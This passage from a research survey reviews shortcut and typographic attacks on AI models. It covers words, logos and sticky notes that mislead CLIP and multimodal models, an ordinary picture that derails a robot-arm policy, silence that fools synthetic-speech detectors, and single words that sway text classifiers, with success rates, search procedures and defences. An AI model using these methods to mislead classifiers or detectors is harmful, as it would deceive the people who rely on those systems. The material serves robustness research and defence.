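| Object drawn | Wrong label | Words from chosen neurons | Words from random neurons | Words closest to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird | Frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ship | Automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship | Truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
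| Horse | Automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The random neurons are a useful control because they also led to crowded, unusual scenes but caused almost no errors. The last column uses CLIP's word vectors without any information about its neurons. For birds and frogs, this method did nearly as well, and the results for that pair varied widely between runs.

Most pictures failed to fool CLIP, but an attacker can generate many and keep the ones that work. These pictures aren't strictly shortcut edits, because they have no original that CLIP classified correctly. Drawing the same dog with and without the added objects would provide that original.

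### Later searches, and a patch that needed none

Newer methods examine CLIP in finer detail. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits CLIP's internal vector into many components, of which only a few are active for any picture. For a component with activation a_j, they estimated its contribution to the match y between a picture and a text as

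a_j · ∂y/∂a_j.

They flagged hundreds of components that contributed a lot but did not match any expected label. Some were linked to words with several meanings and others to peculiarities of the training data. This method also uses gradients and, like a heatmap, only produces candidates that still need to be tested.

Testing such candidates can also be automated. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent proposes a visual attribute that a model may depend on, runs experiments, and revises its proposal if the results do not fit. The study tested the agent on 130 models built to depend on particular attributes, then used it to find such dependencies in CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8.

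An ordinary image chosen by a good guess can sometimes replace a patch optimised with gradients. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, tried both kinds of patch against π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Their ordinary image was a picture of a robot gripper, an idea they took from an earlier attack. Each patch appeared for ten frames at a time. The table shows the share of simulated tasks that the robot completed.

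| Patch | 3 appearances | 10 appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 46.8% | 26.0% |
| Picture of a gripper | 30.4% | 4.4% |

Without any patch, the robot completed 54.4% of the tasks. The ordinary picture did more damage than the optimised patch, perhaps because the model misidentified it as the robot's own gripper. The comparison is not entirely even, since the patch was optimised to distort one component of the arm's movement, not to make the task fail. Horiba and colleagues also don't report how many tasks the robot completed with a plain or random-noise patch, so the picture's resemblance to the gripper may not be the only cause.

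To defend the model, they studied its internals and found a component whose activation rose when a patch was visible. They weakened this component whenever a detector reported a patch. With ten appearances of the gripper, this raised the completion rate from 4.4% to 33.6%, although they had trained the detector on that same picture.

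## Words and logos that mislead vision-language models

Several of the searches above are for objects that push CLIP towards a chosen class. A piece of paper with the class name on it often does the same without any search.

### How captions teach a model to read

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures and captions from the internet, according to *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025). Training compares the vector of every picture in a batch with the vector of every caption. If s_ij is the similarity of picture i and caption j, the loss for picture i is

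−log [exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ)],

where τ is a scaling number. The loss falls as the picture's vector moves closer to that of its own caption and away from the others. A second term does the same for each caption. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of an apple", and takes the class whose caption is most similar to the picture.

Any feature that identifies the right caption lowers this loss. If a poster shows a saxophone and the words "Jazz Festival", and its caption is "Jazz festival poster", CLIP can match the image to the caption by reading the words alone.

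Captions on the web often repeat words visible in the picture. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion web pictures with captions. They found text in 54.6% of the pictures, and in about 61% of those, the caption repeated at least one of the visible words.

Lin and colleagues then painted over words in pictures and measured CLIP's similarity score between each picture and its caption. The average score for pictures with text was 0.336. It fell to 0.299 when they removed only the words that the caption repeated, but only to 0.334 when they painted over random areas instead. LAION's makers had kept only pairs with a CLIP score of at least 0.28. This favoured captions that repeat visible words, so CLIP's bias towards such captions affected the data used to train later models.

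To find out what CLIP learns from such captions, the team trained small CLIP models on three million pairs each. The table shows how well a ResNet-50 version classified ImageNet photographs.

| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4% |
| No text in the picture | 22.8% |
| Text in the picture, none of it in the caption | 19.3% |
| At least half of the caption's words in the picture | 2.1% |
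| All of the caption's words in the picture | 1.2% |

Text in the training pictures did little harm unless the captions repeated it. When they did, the models became good at matching printed words to captions but learned little about objects.

The horse tag gave a classifier a shortcut to only one class, but for a model that can read text in images, the written name of any class can serve as a shortcut to that class.

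### The apple and the iPod

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. They then put handwritten labels on everyday objects. In the best-known case, shown in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP labelled an apple with a paper note reading "iPod" as an iPod. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* calls this a typographic attack and says it needs "no more technology than pen and paper".

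To measure success rates, Goh and colleagues digitally wrote a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted a success if the edit changed the model's top prediction to the target class.

| Written text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
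| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The text does not have to name the class. One neuron responded to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and "$", which led the team to try dollar signs. They chose their texts by inspecting neurons or by trying short class names, so the rates apply to well-chosen words rather than typical ones. They also report no control with unrelated words, although covering part of a photograph is unlikely to make it look like a waste container.

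Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) used a more exact control in *SCAM*. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word written on it. The team then made a second version of each photograph by painting over the handwriting in the colour of the note, so that the two versions differ only in the writing.

Each model had to choose between the object and the written word. On average, 99 models of the CLIP type were 26 percentage points less accurate when the word was visible. The accuracy of one OpenAI CLIP model, ViT-L-14-336, fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. Random guessing would score 50%, so this model usually chose the word.

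When the team added the same words by computer, the average loss was 36 points, so tests with typed words may overstate the effect of handwriting on these models.

### A search for misleading words and logos

Defenders can anticipate an attack that uses a class name. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) looked for other words and graphics, which they call artefacts, that have the same effect. Their search needs the model's answers but not its gradients.

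1. Use CLIP to search CC12M, a public collection of web pictures, for phrases such as "a photo of a graphic", and keep the best-matching 1%.
2. Sort the results with text-recognition software into words, graphics with text and graphics without text. Discard any text that exactly matches a class name. About 87,000 artefacts remain.
3. Paste each artefact at a random position on pictures of other classes, using ten pictures per class, and compute its score for the target class c*.
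4. Keep the artefacts with the highest scores, try each at several positions, and choose the best one.

The score in step 3 is the share of the n edited pictures that the model assigns to the target class:

P(a) = (1/n) Σ_i 1[f(x_i with a) = c*],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ten pictures per class are few, but the estimated success rates changed little when the team used more. Leaving the choice of position until last greatly reduces the number of queries.

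Some of the artefacts they found are in the table.

| Target class | Words | Graphics with text | Graphics without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | "J^P^N", "katsu" | "Japan Cloud" | Red-and-white designs |
| Brown hair | "cRown", "DARK" | Brand names containing "Brown" | Brown logos, animal symbols |
| Boeing | "BING" | "The Boring Company" | Basketball team logos |

The filter in step 2 removes only exact matches, so the words include misspellings and near-synonyms, such as "KID" for "child". Attacks that use these words are therefore close to the original typographic attack. Some graphics can also be legitimate cues. The Airbus logo, one of the artefacts for "Airbus", would be good evidence of the manufacturer if it appeared on the side of an aircraft.

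### The masking check

To exclude errors that come merely from covering part of the picture, Qraitem and colleagues also test each one with a plain block in place of the artefact. Write x_a for the picture with the artefact, x_m for the picture with the block, and c for the correct class. The success rate is

(1/N) Σ 1[f(x_a) = c* and f(x_m) = c],

where N is the number of pictures that the model still classifies correctly with the block.

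For example, the word "KID" at the top of an old man's portrait might hide his grey hair. If the model also misjudges his age when a plain block hides the hair, the portrait is excluded from the success rate. The attack succeeds if the model answers "elderly" with the block and "child" with the word. If a model classifies 80 of 100 portraits correctly with the block, and labels 60 of those 80 "child" with the word, the success rate is 60/80, or 75%.

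Unlike the makers of SNAFUE, the team calculated its final rates on pictures that it had not used in the search.

The check does not show whether an unrelated word would work equally well, because a plain block has no letters. Requiring the model to choose the target class usually helps with this, but the gender and smiling tasks have only two possible answers, so any error counts as a hit on the target. This may partly explain why success rates were higher for pictures of people than for aircraft and countries. Qraitem and colleagues suggest a different reason, that text on the web often accompanies pictures of people.

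### Results by artefact and model

Each artefact was a tenth the size of the picture. The best attacks succeeded about 90% of the time, and some combinations of a word and a graphic came close to 100%.

| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Artefact | Words worked best, then graphics with text, then graphics without text |
| Training method | CLIP was the most vulnerable; SigLIP and LLaVA were moderately less so |
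| Training data | Models trained on DataComp were only slightly less vulnerable than those trained on LAION |
| Size of the image encoder | Words misled the largest encoder, ViT-L-14, more often than the smaller ones |

SigLIP scores each image-caption pair separately instead of comparing captions within a batch. LLaVA connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model. The DataComp dataset is more carefully filtered, but its filters select for image quality and similarity to standard test sets and do not target logos or visible words.

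Artefacts usually worked best at the top centre, where web pictures often have headlines. Smaller or fainter ones worked less well, though words lost less of their effect than graphics.

Artefacts found on one model also worked on others, with success rates of up to 90%. The success rate dropped most on a SigLIP model. An attacker can therefore search for artefacts on a freely available model and use them against one that they cannot query often.

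### Why larger encoders can be easier to mislead

Qraitem and colleagues attribute the result for ViT-L-14 to its greater ability to recognise letters. A model has to make out a word before it can match that word to a caption.

Model size itself may not matter, however. Across 99 models, Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between size and loss of accuracy, but models that divide the picture into smaller patches were generally easier to mislead. The three encoders that Qraitem and colleagues compared differ in both model size and patch size. ViT-B-32 divides an input 224 pixels wide into 7 × 7 = 49 patches and ViT-L-14 divides it into 16 × 16 = 256, so the larger model also processes letters in finer detail. Among models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B-16 and the far larger ViT-bigG-14 did about equally well against handwritten notes, at 69.2% and 70.9%.

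Training data made a larger difference in the same tests. A ViT-B-16 trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection, scored 88.7%, while one trained on a subset selected by CLIP similarity scored 71.2%. This fits Lin and colleagues' account that selecting by CLIP similarity favours captions that repeat words visible in the image.

A model that matches printed words more strongly is not always easier to mislead. Lin and colleagues found that a model trained on LAION-2B gave printed words and their captions higher similarity scores than OpenAI's CLIP did. Yet handwritten notes misled the LAION-2B version of ViT-L-14 less, and it scored 62.5% compared with 40.1% for OpenAI's version. The result seems to depend on how much weight the model gives the word compared with the object.

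Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, traced this weight to particular attention heads. An attention head is a part of the encoder that combines information from different patches. For patch i, it takes a weighted average of what the other patches contain. Liu and colleagues choose random directions in the head's output and compute

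A_ij (V_j − F_i),

where A_ij is the weight that the head gives patch j, V_j is the strength of the chosen direction in that patch, and F_i is the weighted average. The result is large when the head gives the patch a lot of weight and the patch contains more of that direction than average. In some heads, the largest values fall on the written word.

*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, finds such heads in the later layers of the encoder. Liu and colleagues disabled them, or redirected their attention away from the text, without retraining the model. Accuracy on attacked pictures rose substantially, so the encoder must still have held information about the object.

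### Describing the artefact in the prompt

Changing the captions can also help. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) added the misleading word to CLIP's caption for every class, and reports that this almost prevented the attack. For the apple, the captions would be:

- an image of an apple with the word "iPod" written on it
- an image of an iPod with the word "iPod" written on it

With ordinary captions, the note makes the picture more similar only to "iPod". Here both captions contain the word, so the note gives neither an advantage, and the answer can depend on the fruit.

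Qraitem and colleagues extended this defence to graphics. For CLIP, they used one program to read any text, another to find logos, and a captioning model to describe them, for instance as "a yellow sign with a black hazard symbol". For LLaVA, they asked the model to describe any text or graphics before it answered. This reduced attack success rates by up to 15%.

It helped least against graphics without text because, according to Qraitem and colleagues, these don't mislead the model through words. A prompt can repeat a written word exactly but can only describe a logo. If a logo's colour leads the model to predict "brown hair", a caption that mentions only the logo's shape leaves out the cause. Attacks using these graphics also had the lowest success rates to begin with, so there was less room for improvement.

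In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested the defence on newer models and compared it with their own. Their method prompts the model to identify visible words that might affect its answer. It then makes two copies of the picture, replacing those words with different terms unrelated to the picture or the question. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, the method uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the original one. The table shows accuracy on 8,558 attacked pictures.

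| Model | No defence | Describing the artefact | Replacing the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 73.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 45.2% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 85.8% |

Describing the artefact also turned between 2.3% and 13.0% of correct answers into wrong ones. More than half of the pictures contain misleading text written by a multimodal model, and these were much harder than the pictures with handwritten sticky notes. Without a defence, GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered 99% of the questions about pictures with handwritten notes, but only 54.8% of those about pictures with model-written text.

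Replacing words has a cost when the question is about the text itself. On such questions, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its usual score.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the words mislead models through their appearance or their meaning. On 600 attacked pictures, two models averaged 57.1% accuracy. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the words raised this to 64.6%. Removing the words or destroying their meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for the original pictures.

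### Handwritten notes and current multimodal models

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested their sticky notes on models that answer questions in words. The two answer options were again the object and the written word.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
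| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models use ViT-L-14-336, the encoder that scored 33.9% by itself. A larger language model seems to make better use of the encoder's output. But large models don't always score well. Llama 3.2 Vision has 90 billion parameters and scored only 71.0%.

Newer models remain easy to mislead when the picture itself gives little evidence. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, asked models whether pictures were real photographs or the work of an image generator. They added one of the following at the top of each picture:

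- two random words, such as "piano basket", as a control
- the wrong answer, "REAL" or "FAKE"
- a file path containing the wrong answer
- a logo, Getty Images to suggest a real photograph or Gemini to suggest a generated one

The table gives success rates on pictures that each model had classified correctly. "Reasoning" means the model works through the problem in writing before it answers.

| Model | Correct answer | Random words | Wrong answer | File path | Logo |
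|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Real | 6.7% | 32.9% | 79.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Fake | 3.9% | 45.2% | 17.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Real | 8.9% | 61.0% | 97.4% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Fake | 6.9% | 37.2% | 13.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.8, no reasoning | Real | 15.8% | 42.4% | 89.9% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3.8, no reasoning | Fake | 4.7% | 43.3% | 12.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.8, reasoning | Real | 24.6% | 87.1% | 99.2% | 74.8% |
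| Qwen3.8, reasoning | Fake | 14.6% | 68.8% | 22.2% | 45.6% |

The random words rule out covering part of the picture as the main cause. But these are not clear cases of a shortcut edit, because people often cannot tell whether a picture is real either. Some image generators also stamp a logo on their output, so a Gemini logo is reasonable evidence that a picture was generated. Even without an attack, GPT-5.4 recognised only 48.7% of the generated pictures, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 41.8%.

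Reasoning usually made the models easier to mislead. Lee and colleagues tested three models with and without reasoning on two datasets. Attacks using wrong answers, file paths or logos succeeded more often with reasoning in 31 of 36 comparisons. In their examples, the added text appears as evidence in the written reasoning. Qwen3.8 also made more errors with random words when it reasoned, so part of the increase comes from a general loss of stability.

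Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3.5 and found that larger models were not safer in this task. The word "FAKE" misled the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, on 56.7% of real photographs, and the largest, with 27 billion, on 88.8%. Larger language models had usually resisted sticky notes better. This may be because a clock beside a note is easy to recognize, while the signs of a generated image are faint and a written label is easier to use.

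Misleading words can also reach a model through sound. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) added such words to both the speech and the on-screen text of videos. On WorldSense, a set of questions about videos, the attack's success rate against Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 9.5% to 43.4%.

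## Silence in speech recordings and single words in text

Detectors of synthetic speech label a recording as real or fake. In a standard dataset for training them, the real recordings begin and end with more silence than the fake ones, so a detector can learn to use silence as a shortcut.

### Silence at the ends of a recording

*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) described this difference in the ASVspoof 2019 dataset. Text-to-speech programs usually produce no silence before or after the words, and engineers usually trim silence from the training recordings.

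The team trained a small network on only the length of the silence at the start of each recording. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects real recordings as often as it accepts fake ones, was 15.1%. Guessing would give 50%. The team also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network for sequences, on full recordings. Its equal error rate rose from 7.35% on unaltered test recordings to 35.32% after the team trimmed the silence from both ends.

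Silence can also be legitimate evidence that speech is synthetic, since a synthesis program may not reproduce faint background noise or traces of a microphone. Müller and colleagues object only to the uneven length of the silences.

In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) found that the real test recordings began with a median of 0.77 seconds of silence, and the fake ones with 0.05 seconds. They trained a small classifier on the output of each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a network pretrained on speech. The table shows one version of the classifier for layer 4.

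| Training recordings | Test recordings | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | Untrimmed | 1.48% |
| Untrimmed | Trimmed | 7.75% |
| Trimmed | Untrimmed | 5.37% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 5.99% |

The classifier trained on untrimmed recordings made about five times as many errors when silence was trimmed from the test recordings. Training on trimmed recordings nearly removed this dependence on silence, but the error rate was still about four times the original 1.48%. Much of the original accuracy on this dataset therefore came from silence. Across all layers, trimming only the test recordings raised the error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, and layer 4 was the least affected.

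The same classifiers behaved differently on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures, where trimming changed the error rate by at most 1.1 points.

Silence can also indicate the opposite class. *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (Chettri, Stoller and colleagues, 2019) studied replay attacks, in which someone plays a recording of a real speaker to a microphone. In its data, the fake recordings had more silence at the end. Removing this silence from the test recordings raised one network's equal error rate from 5.98% to 19.8%.

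Pauses between words matter less than silence at the start and end of a recording. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) reports that removing the pauses raised one detector's weighted error score from 0.426 to 0.471, while removing the silence at both ends raised it to 0.908.

### A causal diagram of a recording

Trimming shows that a detector needs silence, but not that added silence makes it accept a fake. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, tested this by adding silence. They began with a diagram of how a recording comes about. Its starting point is M, the source of the voice, which is either a human vocal tract or a synthesis program. Three kinds of features then shape the recording:

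- Z, traces of the synthesis itself, such as irregularities in the phase of the sound wave
- C_d, results of other choices by the program's makers, such as how much silence to leave
- C_i, effects unrelated to the source, such as compression on a telephone line

In this report's terms, Z is a core feature of fake speech and C_d is a spurious one. Rubio and colleagues say that a detector has a shortcut if C_d is associated with the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation still depends on C_d when Z is held fixed.

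Editing a finished recording cannot change how the voice was produced, so adding silence changes C_d but leaves Z intact. Other edits are harder to interpret. When the team removed all frequencies below 2 kHz from both real and fake recordings, every detector did much worse, but the removal may have hidden the traces in Z.

### Adding four seconds of silence

The team added four seconds of digital silence or white noise to the start or end of recordings. They measured the relative change in a detector's cost,

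(cost after − cost before) / cost before,

and kept the threshold between "real" and "fake" fixed. They tested five detectors built on XLS-R, another pretrained speech network. Standard training distorted the recordings and added noise. The alternative also trimmed silence at random and simulated echoes and telephone compression.

The table shows the effect of adding silence to the start of only the fake recordings in ASVspoof 2019. The last column follows from the two before it.

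| Training method | Cost before | Relative change | Approximate cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, XLS-R unchanged | 0.109 | +1.43 | 0.26 |
| Standard | 0.004 | +63.73 | 0.26 |
| Standard, more data | 0.006 | +15.60 | 0.10 |
| With trimming | 0.203 | +0.49 | 0.30 |
| With trimming, more data | 0.261 | −0.22 | 0.20 |

For the second detector, the cost rose to about 65 times its original value because the detector accepted many more fakes as real. Adding silence to the real recordings too made the relative change slightly smaller, at +63.07, so the silence did not make the detector reject real recordings, whereas general damage to the recordings might have. White noise had about the same effect as silence, so the effect is not specific to digital silence.

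Rubio and colleagues conclude that training with trimming fully removes the dependence on silence. However, the methods differ less in absolute change than in relative change. Silence raised the cost by about 0.25 for the standard detector and 0.10 for the one trained with trimming, which ended with the higher cost. The relative change looks large for the standard detector partly because its original cost was almost zero.

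The same problem affects the comparison with ASVspoof 2021, which contains speech sent over telephone and internet connections. The standard detector's relative change on this data was only +0.57. But its cost before the edit was 0.302, so the absolute increase was about 0.17, or two thirds of the increase on the 2019 data.

Training with trimming also raised the cost on unaltered recordings from 0.004 to 0.203. Trimming may not account for all of the increase, because the same training also added echoes, noise and compression. Elabid and Arar's comparison better isolates the effect of trimming.

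The length of the added silence could also distort the result. The detectors take 64,600 samples of sound, about four seconds. If the software keeps only the beginning of a longer recording, adding four seconds of silence at the start leaves 600 samples of the voice, less than 0.04 seconds, so the detector would be labelling an almost empty recording. Adding silence at the end avoids this problem and still produced a relative change of +43.73.

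### Sounds that accompany other sounds

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers on five classes of everyday sounds. They chose clips so that one class always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter, and then tested the classifiers on clips without the accompanying sound.

The classifiers recognised about 15 percentage points fewer clips of applause without laughter, 26 points fewer of cars without male speech, 35 points fewer of birds without wind and 54 points fewer of liquids without female speech. Bolaños and colleagues report drops half as large because they average the results for the chosen class and the other classes, whose clips stayed the same. They found no significant change for dogs or ticking clocks.

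These tests compare different clips. A shortcut edit would instead mix laughter into a recording of a dog to test whether the label changed to "applause". Unlike a patch pasted over a photograph, the laughter would not replace any of the original recording, though it could drown out the barking.

### How UNMASK finds patterns in text

A text classifier can rely on particular words in the same way. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) mainly studied classifiers that compare two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. The method has five steps.

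1. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, for instance depending on whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no" or "not".
2. A program runs this code on 5,000 training examples. It keeps patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
3. The program then looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. It keeps the pattern if the classifier wrongly gives the associated label more often than when the pattern is absent.
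4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
5. The program compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. A pattern passes if removing it lowers the probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant.

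GPT-4o suggested 625 patterns for MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, and ten remained after the second step. The table shows five of these ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the associated label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. BERT and RoBERTa are the language models the team trained as classifiers.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in probability, points | BERT | RoBERTa |
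|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Passed | Passed |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Passed | Passed |
| Negative word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Passed | Passed |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Passed | Failed |
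| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Failed | Failed |

Nine of the ten patterns passed on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed on both, and Ravuru and Srivastava offer it as an example of a pattern that is associated with a label but that the models don't use. But they had only 27 edited examples for it, and its average effect was larger than that of the pattern in the row above, which passed on BERT, so the test may have had too little data. The three patterns that failed only on RoBERTa are better evidence, since they had 47 to 78 examples each and effects of less than 3 points.

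An edit can also pass the code's check for removing a pattern when the pattern is still there. In one example, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The code's list of negative words includes "can't" but not "cannot", so it counted the negation as gone.

### Toxic comments and film reviews

The team also tested classifiers of toxic online comments. All ten patterns passed on both models. Removing racial or ethnic terms lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 48.5 percentage points, and removing religious terms lowered it by 43.0. These figures overstate the effect of each pattern, because the edits usually removed several patterns at once. When each edit removed only one pattern, nine of the ten still passed on BERT.

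The largest effect, 66.8 points, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so they are arguably a core feature. UNMASK shows that a classifier uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the pattern is spurious.

None of the 13 patterns that the team could test in film reviews passed. Most consisted of words such as "terrible" and "excellent". Removing them while keeping the review's opinion the same changed the probability by less than one percentage point on average, so the classifier did not depend on those particular words.

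### One added word

UNMASK removes patterns from a text, whereas a shortcut edit adds one. Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each word in a comment and labels the comment "toxic" if the total, called the logit, is positive. Suppose also that many toxic comments in its training data mention Muslims, so "Muslim" has a weight of +2.0, while "elderly" has a weight of +0.1.

| Sentence | Logit | Probability of "toxic" |
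|---|---|---|
| My neighbour baked us bread. | −1.5 | 18% |
| My elderly neighbour baked us bread. | −1.4 | 20% |
| My Muslim neighbour baked us bread. | +0.5 | 62% |

Adding "Muslim" changes the label to "toxic", although a reader would call all three sentences harmless. The control edit, "elderly", also adds one word about the neighbour but leaves the label unchanged.

Adding a word is harder when the label depends on the exact meaning. Putting "not" into a hypothesis could turn an entailment into a real contradiction. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) avoids this by adding a phrase that is always true, "and false is not true". If h is the hypothesis,

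h and TRUE = h,

so the correct label stays the same even though the sentence now contains "not". The test also has a version with "and true is true", which can serve as a control because it has no negative word. In an example from *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), the premise "Then he ran" comes with the hypothesis "He ran like an athlete and false is not true". The logic is sound, but few people would write such a sentence.

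### Keeping the correct label

Adding silence cannot turn a synthetic voice into a human one, so the correct label stays the same even if listeners cannot tell which it is. Removing silence is riskier because software has to decide where the speech begins. Elabid and Arar's main setting trimmed sound more than 40 decibels quieter than the loudest part of the recording. Their strictest setting, 15 decibels, removed a median of 54% of each real recording and may have cut off quiet speech.

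In text, changing one word can change the correct label. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes an attack that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". This made a negative text positive, so a classifier was right to change its answer.

People who edit text by hand to mislead a classifier also often change the meaning for readers. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants changed words to mislead a sentiment classifier and succeeded about half the time. Other readers still saw the original sentiment in 58% of those successes, so only about 29% of all attempts misled the classifier without changing the sentiment for readers.

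In UNMASK, a human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits. The correct label still applied after editing in 49 of 50 toxic comments and 45 of 50 sentence pairs. The five sentence-pair failures were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely". That change can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair but would seldom make a toxic comment harmless.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tests separately whether readers give the edited text the same label, whether it seems natural and whether it keeps its meaning. A shortcut edit only has to keep the label the same. For example, changing "my neighbour" to "my Muslim neighbour" adds information, but the sentence is still harmless.

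When the label depends on the exact meaning, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking people whether the edit preserved that meaning, rather than how similar the two texts are. "The film was good" and "The film was not good" look similar but express opposite opinions.

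## Access and computing cost compared with gradient attacks

Adding a word to a comment or silence to a recording takes no computing once the attacker knows what to add. Finding out what to add takes work, and how much depends on how much of the model the attacker can see.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with the model's weights has the most access and can compute gradients, record activations and draw heatmaps. An attacker who sees only output scores can still tell whether a change has brought the model closer to an error. One who sees only labels learns nothing from a change until the label flips. An attacker who cannot query the model may have a similar one to attack and can hope the result transfers. Someone who has only the training data, or knows how people collected it, can guess a shortcut without running any model.

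This order is only a rough guide, because an attacker who sees only labels may also own a similar model. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks and considered query access, the detail of the answers, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's data separately. Many commercial services return scores for only their few likeliest answers, but only one of the 164 attacks targeted that case. When the team adapted a score-based attack to it, an attack that used only labels mostly did better, despite using less information.

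The table classifies the earlier cases by the access researchers used to find them. A pass is one run through the model, forwards or backwards. The last column does not count the final use of the edited input.

| Edit | Access used in the search | Gradients in the search | Passes per new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack with k steps | Weights | Yes | 2k |
| Baseball, air tank, noodles, traffic light, cat on an envelope, dollar signs | Weights | Yes | 0 |
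| Spider's web, bird feeder | Weights | Yes | 0 |
| Source tag, dark border, bands of sky | Weights, for maps of the evidence | No | 0 |
| Scenes drawn from CLIP's neurons | Weights | No | About 4 to 19 drawings per success |
| Firemen beside a peafowl | Training pictures and CLIP's weights | Only to train the last layer | 0 |
| Zoom | Output scores | No | 50 |
| Small camera moves | Output scores | No | Varies |
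| Chinese characters | Output scores | No | 0 |
| Negative words, religious and ethnic terms | Training text and output scores | No | 0 |
| Words and logos from web pictures | Labels | No | 0 |
| Street scene without a hydrant, umbrella in sunshine | Answers in words | No | 0 |
| Street patches that suggest a car | Training data and a proxy model | No | Up to 198 |
| Silence, ink, choice of phone, padding, accompanying sounds, planted marks | Knowledge of the training data | No | 0 |
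| Class name on a note, "REAL" or "FAKE" label | Knowledge that models read text | No | 0 |
| Picture of a robot gripper | A guess from an earlier attack | No | 0 |

Researchers often used more access than the edit required. Heatmaps revealed the source tag, but anyone browsing the horse pictures could have seen it.

### Cost per image

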